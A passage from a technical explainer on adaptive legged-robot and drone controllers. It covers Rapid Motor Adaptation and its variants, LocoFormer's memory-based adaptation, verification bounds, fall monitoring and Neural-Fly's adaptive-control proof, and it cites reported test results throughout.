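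The researchers also recorded the estimate while the robot crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic. When the robot began to slip, the first and fifth of the eight numbers shifted, the knee torque rose, and the gait recovered its rhythm. The two numbers stayed at their new values while the surface was slippery. RMA succeeded in 90% of the runs over oil.

### When the estimate is wrong

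The base policy learned to walk with correct values of z. On the robot, it gets the estimate ẑ instead, with no indication of how accurate the estimate is. If ẑ corresponds to firm ground while the robot is on ice, the policy will produce a gait for firm ground.

One reason the estimate can be wrong is that, for up to half a second after the robot steps onto ice, the module's window still contains readings from before the step. A shorter window drops old readings sooner but is more sensitive to measurement error. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a different kind of controller that compares the robot's recent motion with the predictions of several simulated models and adopts the model that fits best. Because of the same tradeoff, its error in estimating friction was lowest at an intermediate window length.

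The robot may also meet a condition that training left out. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, trained RMA in simulation on a healthy four-legged robot and on one with a locked knee in the front right leg. When they locked the knee of another leg instead, the robot soon fell in two cases out of three. On a six-legged robot, they trained RMA with three particular joints disabled in turn and then disabled others. In 20 seconds, the robot covered more than 13 meters with one middle-leg joint disabled but less than 2 meters with one in the front left leg disabled. Guo and Gao ran RMA as a baseline for a rival method, so RMA's developers might have tuned it better. Still, the uneven results make behavior hard to predict, because success with one untrained fault gave little indication of success with the next.

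Some conditions affect the robot's motion too little to be estimated accurately from it. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. The encoder compressed 147 quantities into eight numbers, which the module had to estimate from about two seconds of history, but its error never became small. In simulated runs of up to 20 seconds, the robot stayed upright for an average of 11.4 seconds with ordinary RMA and 14.2 seconds with a controller that had access to the true values.

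Their remedy, A-RMA, adds a third phase of training, in which the researchers freeze the adaptation module and retrain the base policy by reinforcement learning, this time with the module's imperfect estimates as input. The policy can then learn how much to rely on each of the eight numbers. Average time upright rose to 14.0 seconds, almost as long as with the true values, and the jerkiness of the joints fell by two-thirds. The robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before. A controller that computed the estimate only once, at the start, stayed upright for an average of just 7.1 seconds. Each average comes from only ten runs, but the gap is large. On the real Cassie, a single A-RMA policy towed a wheeled load of about 40 kilograms, crossed wet plastic, and walked over scattered foam and planks.

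The third phase prepares the policy for the errors this module makes in simulation, but an unfamiliar fault may cause different errors. Because the policy is fitted to this module, engineers who later install a better one would have to retrain the policy, or at least repeat the original tests on the new combination.

Another remedy is to train the policy to manage without the estimate and to cut the estimate off when it looks unreliable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, did this for a four-legged robot with a depth camera. One network turns the images into a description of the terrain and computes its own uncertainty. A gate replaces the description with zeros when the images look corrupted. In simulation, the researchers blocked or scrambled the images on five kinds of ordinary terrain:

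- A policy that had never practiced without the terrain description succeeded in none of its 100 runs on any terrain.
- A policy that had practiced, but had no gate, succeeded in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the terrain.
- The full system, with practice and the gate, succeeded in 95% to 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the practice. RMA's base policy had none, which may explain why it did so badly without its module.

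Engineers can also retrain the policy over a longer period instead of having it adapt within half a second. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of data from a real robot, fitted a model of its motion, and continued training the policy inside that model. The original policy had failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram payload and all five on oil. The retrained policy succeeded in 80% of trials with the payload and 100% on oil. This method is far too slow for a robot that has just stepped on ice, but it gives engineers time to test the new weights before the robot returns to work.

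### Estimates that an engineer can read

The oil run showed that two of RMA's eight numbers respond to slipping, but not what either number means or which values would be alarming. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, observe that this opacity makes safety certification and fault diagnosis harder. They studied a drone controller of the same type and tried to translate its eight latent numbers into physical quantities.

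Latent estimates are hard to translate into physical parameters because different bodies can behave alike. A heavy drone may move exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors, and a controller that only chooses motor speeds doesn't need to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network to turn each latent estimate into a spread of possible drones, each described by 19 physical parameters. To check the translation, they fed the parameters to a conventional controller and compared its motor commands with those the policy had issued in real flight. On the fastest flight the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.08 for a network that gave a single best guess for the parameters. The decoded parameters also predicted how far a gust would push the real drone sideways, but were less accurate about height. The researchers caution that systems with contacts, which include every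 walking robot, may need richer models.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) avoid the translation by estimating physical quantities directly. Their module runs on a 15.7-kilogram Unitree Go2 and uses the last 20 observations and actions, which cover 0.4 seconds. It estimates the mass of the trunk and, for each of the 12 joints, a resting angle, a torque limit and the two ends of the joint's range. These 49 numbers go into a frozen base policy, which was trained in simulation on randomly altered bodies using their true values. In training, trunk mass ranged from 3 kilograms below normal to 7 above.

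The researchers trained the module on 147 million simulated steps from 36 altered bodies. When they abruptly changed the joint limits or the payload mid-run, the estimates reached the true values within about 0.4 seconds, which is also how long the last reading from before the change takes to leave the window. Accuracy was best with a window of around 50 readings, but the researchers chose 20 to balance accuracy and efficiency.

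In simulation they compared five policies while varying the joint limits and the trunk mass:

- The oracle policy received the true description of the body.
- The explicit policy received the module's physical estimates.
- The latent policy received an estimate of the base policy's internal encoding of the joints, along with the estimated trunk mass.
- The end-to-end policy turned the recent history directly into actions, without an estimate.
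- The non-adaptive policy always received the description of an ordinary Go2.

To compare results across conditions, they scored each policy by how much of the gap between the non-adaptive policy and the oracle it closed:

S = (R − R_non-adaptive) / (R_oracle − R_non-adaptive),

where R is the average total reward. The explicit and latent policies both came close to the oracle over a wide range of changes. The end-to-end policy generally did worse than either, and the non-adaptive policy deteriorated quickly as the body departed from normal. The comparison says little about end-to-end control with a long memory, such as LocoFormer, the controller that Liu and colleagues built to adapt over several seconds.

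The explicit policy's success seems to contradict the RMA experiments, where direct estimates of the physical quantities did much worse than latent ones. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. The RMA baseline had to estimate 17 quantities, including the strength of every motor, and many combinations of these would produce nearly the same motion. Li and colleagues varied only the joint limits and the trunk mass in the module's training data, and these affect the robot's movement in different ways. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, also treats the two kinds of estimate as complementary. It assigns effects that are hard to model, such as varying friction and soft ground, to latent estimates, and named quantities to explicit ones.

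The researchers chose the explicit policy for the real robot because they could inspect its estimates during a trial. In some trials, they used software to restrict all three joints of the front right leg to a fraction of their normal range. In others, they strapped on one or two 2.5-kilogram battery packs. The software resisted any movement beyond the restricted range. A trial failed if the robot fell or any joint turned faster than 15 radians per second. The table converts their normalized scores back to ordinary units, with ten trials per entry.

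| Change to the robot | Success, adaptive | Success, non-adaptive | Average time to failure, adaptive | Average time to failure, non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 0.3 of its range | 80% | 20% | 13 s | 5 s |
| Front right leg limited to 0.1 of its range | 30% | 0% | 4 s | 2 s |
| 2.5 kg payload | 70% | 30% | 12 s | 6 s |
| 5 kg payload | 50% | 0% | 10 s | 4 s |

In other trials, the change happened while the robot was walking. With the leg limited to 30% of its range, the robot never lifted it, using it as a crutch, and swung its front left leg to move forward. With 5 kilograms on its back, the robot lowered its trunk and kept each foot on the ground longer.

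Adaptation clearly helped in all four conditions. But the robot failed half the trials with 5 kilograms, well inside the training range, and most of the trials with the tightest lock, so the paper's summary that it walks stably with a fully locked leg and with 5 kilograms overstates the results. With only ten trials, the success rates are also imprecise. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The project page for an earlier version of the work claims that the adaptive policy also matches the oracle in the real world, but the hardware trials in the August 2026 paper did not include an oracle.

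### How the split helps a verifier

RMA and its successors use one network to process the history of observations and actions and another to choose the next action, and a verifier can exploit this separation. This is an inference from the design; neither Kumar and colleagues nor Li and colleagues carried out such an analysis.

In RMA, half a second of history amounts to 2,100 numbers (50 readings of 30 states and 12 actions). All of it reaches the base policy through the eight numbers of ẑ, apart from the previous action, which the policy sees directly. Suppose an engineer has tested the robot with each of the eight numbers between some lower and upper limit. One extra line of code can then clip the estimate:

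ẑ_clipped = min(max(ẑ, lower limit), upper limit).

The base policy now receives only values inside the tested box, even if the module has a bug or a broken sensor fills the module's input window with bad data. The verifier can therefore ignore histories and check a frozen function of the state, the previous action and eight bounded inputs.

Clipping limits adaptation. RMA carried 12 kilograms after training with at most 6, and a clip based on the training loads might have prevented that. Limiting each number separately also allows combinations that the encoder never produces. Wang and colleagues faced a related problem because their policy had never practiced with values between the full terrain description and none, so they made their gate either pass the description unchanged or block it completely. Limits are easier to choose for readable estimates. An engineer can justify limiting the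 estimated trunk mass to between 3 kilograms below normal and 7 above, and can check the estimate with a scale. For a latent number, the engineer can only go by the values that appeared in simulation.

A second bound limits how much the estimate can alter any one action. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, define a Lipschitz-constrained policy as one whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. Apply the definition to the estimate alone, with the state x and the previous action a′ held fixed, and call the constant L. If the estimate stays within a distance r of a reference value z_0, then

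‖π(x, a′, ẑ) − π(x, a′, z_0)‖ ≤ L · ‖ẑ − z_0‖ ≤ L · r.

With L = 0.5 radian per unit of estimate and r = 0.2, no joint target can move by more than 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The A1's joint controller multiplies errors in angle by 55, so the immediate change in torque is at most 5.5 newton-meters. Because r is a straight-line distance in eight dimensions, an engineer who clips each number separately has to keep each one within 0.2/√8, or about 0.07, of its reference value to keep the total distance within 0.2.

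These values of L and r are only illustrative, and finding the real L takes work. Trying many pairs of estimates gives a lower bound on L, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Engineers can get one by multiplying together the constants of the network's layers, although the product may greatly exceed the true value (*Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, 2026). They can also build the limit into the network. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) does this by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. He and Nakamura point out that training often enforces the limit only indirectly or as a penalty, and a penalty does not guarantee any particular L. If L is very small, the robot can no longer change its gait enough to cope with a locked leg.

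The bound covers one action at one state, and the path that follows can still diverge. Picture two runs from the same posture, one with estimate ẑ and one with z_0. After the first action the robots are in slightly different positions. From then on the base policy receives different states as well as different estimates, and the inequality no longer applies. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing difference d between the runs by at most A, and that the difference in estimates adds at most c:

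d(t) ≤ c · (A^t − 1) / (A − 1).

If A is 0.9, the difference never exceeds 10c. If A is 1.1, the bound after 100 steps, which is one second of walking, is about 138,000c, too large to be useful.

A legged robot may have no suitable A. Rotating a 20-centimeter leg segment by 0.1 radian moves its end by 2 centimeters, which can be enough to make a foot catch on the edge of a stair instead of clearing it. *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (2026) models walking as smooth motion interrupted by touchdowns and liftoffs, each of which transforms any deviation the robot already has. *Continual Learning and Lifting of Koopman Dynamics for Linear Control* (2024) notes that legged robots are sensitive to noise in their commands and often cannot recover from a failure.

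Small errors can make even a leading walking controller fall on flat ground. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* by training a second network to find harmful sequences of small disturbances and sensor errors. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a smooth policy learns by copying an expert, its small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that is stable by itself. Their setting differs from RMA's, so the result is only an analogy.

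The verifier could skip the bounds and test the whole closed loop on a grid of estimates. With 10 values for each of the eight numbers, the grid has 10^8 points. The first phase of RMA's training ran 1.2 billion steps in a day, and at that speed 10^8 runs of 1,000 steps would take about 12 weeks on the same desktop computer. That is feasible, but the test would cover only one starting posture on one piece of ground, with a fixed estimate in each run. In use, the estimate changes 10 times a second, so one second has (10^8)^10 = 10^80 possible sequences of grid points.

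A short list of possible conditions would greatly reduce this number. To handle a locked leg, *LLA-MPPI* uses five models of the robot: one in normal condition and one for each leg with its three motors disabled. An engineer can run all five through the same tests. But none of them describes a robot with a single weak motor, so the controller would have to treat that robot as either healthy or having a disabled leg. For friction, *LLA-MPPI* had its lowest error with a list of 257 models.

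## LocoFormer: one controller that learns a new body within seconds

Rapid Motor Adaptation uses half a second of motion to adjust a controller trained for one particular robot. Liu and colleagues at the robotics company Skild AI built LocoFormer to control legged and wheeled robots without any description of their bodies. It has to infer a new robot's body from what happens when it moves the joints. Its weights stay frozen, and all the adaptation takes place in a memory of recent observations and actions.

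### Training on 100,000 generated robots

The researchers wrote a program that generated about 100,000 simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, with and without wheels. The program varied properties including the joints and their order, the masses, the joint limits and the strength of the motor control. It copied no commercial robot, and it cannot produce some real designs. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two slanted hip joints, while the generated bipeds have at most one. To run one network on every body, the researchers used a fixed list of joints long enough for most legged robots. The network outputs a target angle for each joint on the list, and each robot uses only the entries for joints it has.

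Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a specialist policy for one robot. It also differed from ordinary training in its unit of practice. An episode contained several trials with the same robot, and the memory carried over from one trial to the next, even after a fall. The basic objective was the expected total reward over the whole episode:

J = E [ sum over trials i and steps t of γ^(t + H_i) · r_i(t) ].

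H_i is the number of steps in the trials before trial i, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a cautious policy earns 5 points in each of three trials, while a policy that tries out risky movements earns 1, then 8, then 8. If γ is close to 1, training favors the second policy, 17 points to 15. A bad first trial can therefore be part of the best strategy. In the full-scale version, the researchers drew a random adaptation time for each episode, allowed any number of trials within that time, and then ran a final trial. They began with short adaptation times and lengthened them later.

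### How far back the memory reaches

LocoFormer is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At every step, each layer of the network combines the current information with stored results from earlier steps. This becomes expensive as the record grows, so Liu and colleagues used a variant called Transformer-XL, which divides the record into segments of L steps. While processing one segment, a layer can also read the stored results of the segment before it. Those results already contain information from the segment before that, so every extra layer extends the memory by one segment. With N layers,

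reach = (N + 1) · L.

The paper's example has six layers and segments of 128 steps, which gives 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second.

On a real robot, the network stores only the latest 2L − 1 = 255 steps, about five seconds. Older events can still affect it indirectly through the stored results. If the store drops its oldest step whenever it adds a new one, traces of an event could pass up through six layers and last for up to 6 × 254 = 1,524 steps, or about 30 seconds, which is longer than the 18 seconds available in training. This upper limit follows from the design, and nobody has measured how much of such a trace survives.

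### Ten unseen robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated copies of ten real robots left out of training. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and stronger randomization. The score is the average distance covered toward a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1, so it doesn't measure how often the robots succeeded or fell.

| Controller | All ten robots | TRON1 |
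|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer on first use | 0.96 ± 0.19 | 0.87 ± 0.31 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 ± 0.13 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
| GRU, a recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 ± 0.41 | 0.03 ± 0.03 |
| Transformer given the body's geometry, with a 64-step memory | 0.78 ± 0.37 | 0.07 ± 0.15 |
| Specialist policy trained on that robot | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

LocoFormer performed nearly as well as the specialists without being told which robot it was controlling. The GRU mostly failed. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, access to the robot's geometry did not make up for a short memory.

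The spread of TRON1's scores is more informative than their average. If the ± figures are standard deviations, 0.31 is nearly the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.87, so the scores must have clustered near 0 and 1. This would happen if about one run in seven ended near the start and the rest reached the goal. After five seconds of adaptation, the share ending near the start would be about one in 20.

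In another test, the researchers doubled the randomization and measured how long generated robots stayed up during six-second runs, using 50,000 episodes for each length of adaptation time. All four kinds of robot stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand.

### Locked knees, stilts and shortened legs

The researchers tested the controller on four physical Unitree robots: the humanoids G1 and H1, the four-legged Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels on its legs. They also changed some of the robots' bodies, in several cases while the robot was moving.

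| Change | Early behavior | Later behavior | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knee locked on a Go2 | Tipped forward | Walked on three legs | 2–3 seconds |
| Wheels locked on a Go2-W | Could no longer roll | Walked, then rolled again once the wheels were free | None given |
| Stilts on the legs | A few unsteady steps | Walked steadily | None given |
| Lower legs removed | Stepped in place | Walked with large swings of the thighs | 7–8 seconds in the text, "tens of seconds" in a caption |
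| Balancing on two legs without ankle motors | Fell on the first attempt | Walked on the third attempt | Three attempts |

Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) explains the last case. The researchers started a quadruped robot upright, and the controller treated it as a small humanoid. With a single point of contact under each leg, the robot fell before the controller could adapt. The researchers placed the record of the failed trial at the start of the memory for the next one, and the third attempt succeeded. The robot then withstood pushes and added weight.

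These demonstrations show that the adaptation works on real machines, but not how often. Apart from the biped's three attempts, LocoFormer reports neither the number of hardware trials nor any success rates. The adaptation time for the shortened legs is also uncertain, because the caption gives "tens of seconds" and the text gives 7 to 8 seconds.

### Tests before and after adaptation

LocoFormer's early and late behavior differ by design, so a test of one does not describe the other. Suppose that 15% of robots fall within five seconds of a fault, and another 1% fall during the following minute. A test that starts scoring after five seconds would count only the 1%. LocoFormer's score of 0.98 likewise leaves out early falls, because a fall during the first five seconds, while the controller adapts, does not lower it. An operator whose robot has just lost the use of a knee needs to know the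 fall rate both during adaptation and afterward.

Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, scored the two periods separately for a simulated six-legged robot. After the robot lost a leg, lost part of a leg or had a leg lock, a search program tried up to ten gaits for a second or two each, without resetting the robot between them. It then ran the best one for three seconds. Compared with keeping the old gait, the search improved the quality of the final gait by 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduced the share of very poor final gaits by almost 18 percentage points. But the score for the whole recovery showed no clear improvement. It rose by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.037), even though it includes the final gait. Kim's program chooses among 24 prepared gaits, so these numbers do not apply to LocoFormer,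 but the same two scores would be suitable for evaluating it.

To learn from falls, a controller has to let the robot fall, which can damage the robot and interrupt training. In one comparison in *SafeFall* (2025), a humanoid that only damped its joints while falling had a peak joint force of 4,780 newtons. A policy trained to fall safely reduced that to 2,444. *SHOES* (2026) adapts walking policies to a robot's footwear by continuing to train them on the robot. The method is not yet practical for footwear that causes frequent falls, because training has to stop after each fall until an operator sets the robot upright.

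A separate monitor could step in before the robot falls. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes one that hands control to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot cannot recover, or when its prediction is very uncertain. In simulation, it predicted every fall. LocoFormer would be harder to monitor because its gait changes. *SafeFall* had to retrain its fall predictor when it switched to a controller with a different walking style, so a predictor fitted to LocoFormer's gait at approval might stop working once the robot adapts. Taking over early would also cut short the failed attempts that the upright quadruped needed in order to learn.

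### Finite memory and lasting effects

LocoFormer's finite memory limits how far its behavior can drift. Even after a year of use, its decisions depend on at most the last 30 seconds or so, so an engineer testing them can ignore anything earlier. There are still far too many possible 30-second histories to check exhaustively. LocoFormer also has no small set of numbers between its memory and its actions that an engineer could clip, unlike Rapid Motor Adaptation, which passes its history through eight such numbers.

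However, the limit applies only to the controller, and an event's physical effects can outlast the controller's memory of it. In the one-number system from the start, for example, the second controller, u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), has a memory of one step. If a is 1.1 and we push x from rest at zero to 1, x is still 0.29 ten steps later. The push left the controller's memory long before then, but it still affects the system's state, and each new action responds to that state.

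If a walking robot falls and bends a leg, the record of the fall disappears from the controller's memory within half a minute, but the leg stays bent. The controller can keep compensating as long as recent steps show the effect of the bend. A weak motor that matters only on steep slopes is harder to compensate for. After a minute on level ground, the memory holds no evidence of the fault, so the robot may stumble on the next slope just as it did on the last one. Other robots of the same model would not benefit from the first stumble either, since each has its own memory.

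The robot's motion can also preserve information that is no longer in the controller's memory. A robot that walks on three legs keeps filling its memory with three-legged walking, which could keep it in that gait after the fault has gone. This did not happen with the Go2-W, which went back to rolling when the researchers released its wheels. But Skild AI says adaptation takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, and the memory does not cover minutes. When adaptation takes that long, the robot's current movement presumably preserves part of what the controller has learned. A verifier who wants to rule out slow drift therefore has to observe the closed loop for longer than the memory lasts.

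An operator could make the robot's first seconds more predictable by loading the same record of a successful trial into its memory at every start, much as Skild's researchers loaded the record of a failed trial before the next attempt. Engineers could then test the robot from that exact memory. The benefit would be temporary, because the robot's own motion replaces the loaded record within about half a minute.

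### Watching the internal state

Liu and colleagues also ran four humanoid variants in 4,096 simulated trials and recorded the average output of the network's second layer. The outputs for the four bodies were similar during the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by five seconds, although the network had received no description of any body.

A monitor might make use of these clusters. Engineers would record the center c_k of the cluster for each body they had tested, then compute during use

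d(t) = smallest distance between h(t) and any c_k,

where h(t) is the current output of the layer. A large d(t) several seconds after a change would suggest that the controller has settled into a state that nobody tested. A move from one cluster to another would suggest that the body has changed, and the robot could slow down or call an operator.

Nobody has reported testing such a monitor on LocoFormer, and it would have limits. A cluster identifies a body but does not show that the gait is safe. The published clusters come from only four simulated humanoids, so damaged robots may not separate as neatly. The signal would also arrive too late in the worst cases, since the upright quadruped fell before the controller had identified its body type.

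### Later controllers from Skild and others

Skild AI has since applied the same idea to handling objects. Its *Introducing S1* (August 2026) described a model that watches one video of a person doing a task, in some cases up to ten minutes long, and then does the task itself with no change to its weights. On tasks absent from its training, S1 completed 66% of individual steps, against 9% for a comparable model that received written instructions. People stepped in after failures to allow every step to be graded, so the 66% figure does not show how often the robot finishes a task unaided. A ten-step task would succeed less than 2% of the time if each step had an independent 66% chance, but the true rate is probably higher because steps are not independent and some tasks are easier than others.

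The video does not fully determine what S1 will do. In one demonstration, a person watered a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that. This flexibility is useful, but someone who approves the video has not necessarily approved the robot's movements.

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports a humanoid that learned soccer before deployment by playing against earlier versions of its own policy for 140 simulated years. In January, the company was already selling its technology for uses such as security inspection, delivery and construction, according to The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026). By September, its software ran on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight earlier in the year, as Popa (2026) reported in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. Those figures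 cover all of Skild's software, so they do not show how many robots rely on adaptation to damage. Skild's technical publications on LocoFormer, S1 and self-play include no safety test of the adaptation period, such as a count of falls or damage in the seconds after a fault. The six-second survival test comes closest, but it used only simulated robots and measured how long they stayed upright, not harm.

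Other developers avoid much of the adaptation period by giving the controller a description of the body. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) argues for this approach when an accurate description exists, partly because methods that infer the body from motion need a warm-up phase. A controller for many bodies may still perform worse than a specialist trained on one. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one policy for 12 humanoids earned about 85% of the specialists' reward, but further training on each robot raised its reward to about 10% above theirs.

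*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) counts its trials on physical robots, which LocoFormer does not. Its policy reads the robot's engineering file, which lists its joints, links and masses, and also keeps a running summary of recent motion. The researchers sent two four-legged robots along a 50-meter outdoor route with slopes and steps, and counted a run as a success only if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or help from an operator.

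| Configuration | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, in an arrangement absent from training | 7 of 10 |

A result of 20 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, and seven out of ten is compatible with anything from 35% to 93%. In the failed runs with the untrained arrangement, the robot did not lift its foot high enough and caught it on branches or raised edges.

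PolyMorph has no separate safety test of adaptation either. When Oh and colleagues measured how accurately simulated robots followed speed commands, they left out the first two seconds after each new command. The hardware trials used robots in settled configurations, with the unused leg already locked. If a leg fails while the robot is walking, the engineering file no longer matches the robot, and only the summary of recent motion can reveal the difference.

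## Neural-Fly: a drone whose adaptation comes with an error bound

For Rapid Motor Adaptation and LocoFormer, only test results indicate how far a robot may stray while it adapts. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, also has a proven limit. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) combines a neural network with an update rule simple enough to analyze with the mathematics of classical adaptive control. The paper proves that the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks exponentially until it is within that limit.

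### Separating the drone from the wind

The force of the wind on a drone depends on the wind itself and on how the drone is moving. Neural-Fly approximates it as a product:

wind force ≈ φ(x) · a.

Here x is a list of 11 numbers giving the drone's velocity, orientation and latest motor commands. The network φ turns them into four basis functions, which are patterns of force that all winds have in common. The network's weights stay frozen in flight. The 12 coefficients in a, four for each direction in space, set the strength of each pattern in the current wind. The true value of a is unknown, so the controller keeps an estimate, â, and updates it 50 times a second.

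To collect training data, the researchers flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor along random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 meters per second. These 12 minutes of flight produced 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have learned to identify each wind from the drone's tilt and memorized a separate output for it. It would then fail when the drone tilted the same way in a different wind. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the basis functions, and trained φ to make that prediction difficult. This moves information about the wind from the frozen network into the coefficients.

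### The update rule and the theorem

The controller commands a force with three parts:

u = u_0 − K·s − φ(x)·â.

The first part, u_0, is the force that the planned motion would need without wind. The second corrects errors, where s is the velocity error plus a multiple of the position error. The third cancels the predicted wind force. The estimate changes according to

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs,

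where y is the wind force calculated from the drone's measured acceleration. The first term pulls the coefficients slowly toward zero. The second corrects the predicted force, and the third reacts to errors in the flight path. P is a table of gains that determines how fast each coefficient moves, and it has its own update rule:

dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφᵀR⁻¹φP.

Engineers choose Q based on how fast they expect the wind to change and R based on the noise in the force measurements. P rises for coefficients that recent data barely constrain, so the controller adjusts those coefficients quickly once it gets informative measurements.

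Under the theorem, the position error eventually satisfies

position error ≤ largest value over time of [ C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖) ].

The size of the bound depends on four things:

- d is the part of the wind force that no mixture of the basis functions can reproduce.
- ε is the noise in the measured force.
- λ‖a‖ is the cost of pulling the coefficients toward zero when the correct values are not zero.
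- da/dt is how fast the correct coefficients change, which depends on how gusty the wind is.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the network and the chosen gains. The theorem holds even if the network outputs only zeros, because the term −K·s stabilizes the drone by itself. A bad network makes d larger, which makes the bound larger. An engineer would need limits on d and on the wind to express the bound in centimeters, and 12 minutes of flight data cannot provide those limits for every wind the drone may meet.

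### Flights in the wind tunnel

O'Connell and colleagues had the drone fly a figure eight, 2.5 meters wide and 1.5 meters tall, in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The table gives the average position error in centimeters over six laps.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear baseline | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
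| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update rule without a network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The nonlinear baseline has no model of the wind force and corrects for it only by slowly accumulating past errors. L1 and INDI, two established methods, estimate the unexplained force directly and subtract it. Their estimates lag slightly behind the true force, and reducing the lag amplifies noise. Neural-Fly can predict how the force will change as the drone turns because φ already contains that relationship. Across the five conditions, Neural-Fly reduced the error by an average of 66% compared with the nonlinear baseline, 42% compared with L1 and 35% compared with INDI.

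The two right-hand columns and the 8.5 m/s column include winds stronger than any in training. Neural-Fly still had the lowest error in all three, but at 12.1 m/s its lead over INDI had shrunk to 14%. This is because the predicted and measured forces differed more in strong winds, which made d larger. The varying wind also produced a larger error than a steady wind with the same average speed, as expected from the da/dt term.

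### A proof with one unknown coefficient

Early adaptive controllers had no such theorem. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an influential rule from 1958 that adjusted a controller's parameter in whichever direction reduced the error. The rule could make the system unstable, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the error. Researchers then began to choose a Lyapunov function first and derive an update rule that kept it from growing.

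A system with one unknown shows how this works. Let x be a drone's unwanted sideways speed, and let

dx/dt = a·x + u,

where the controller does not know a. The engineer wants the speed to die out as if dx/dt = −2x. With the control u = θ·x, that requires θ* = −2 − a, which is also unknown. The update rule is

dθ/dt = −γ·x²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. This is a special case of the system that Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analyzed. For the Lyapunov function, take

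V = ½x² + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

V adds the error in speed to the error in the coefficient. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x·(a + θ)·x − (θ − θ*)·x² = (a + θ*)·x² = −2x².

The unknown θ cancels, and the result is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, which keeps both x and θ bounded. V decreases whenever x is not zero but cannot fall below zero, so x must converge to zero.

Suppose that a = 1, so that the uncontrolled speed grows, with γ = 1 and starting values x = 1 and θ = 0. V begins at 5, which guarantees that x never exceeds √10, or about 3.2. The exact solution peaks at only 1.41. The coefficient θ settles at −2.41 rather than the "correct" −3, but that is enough to make x shrink, and once x reaches zero, no error remains to change θ further. Adaptation can therefore succeed without finding the true value of any parameter, so an engineer cannot infer a from the final θ.

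The proof for Neural-Fly follows the same pattern with V = sᵀMs + (â − a)ᵀP⁻¹(â − a), where M is the drone's mass. The last term of Neural-Fly's update rule, Pφᵀs, produces the cancellation. O'Connell and colleagues warn that an estimator without this term can destabilize the drone unless engineers constrain the learned model and tune the gains with extra care.

### The Rohrs counterexample

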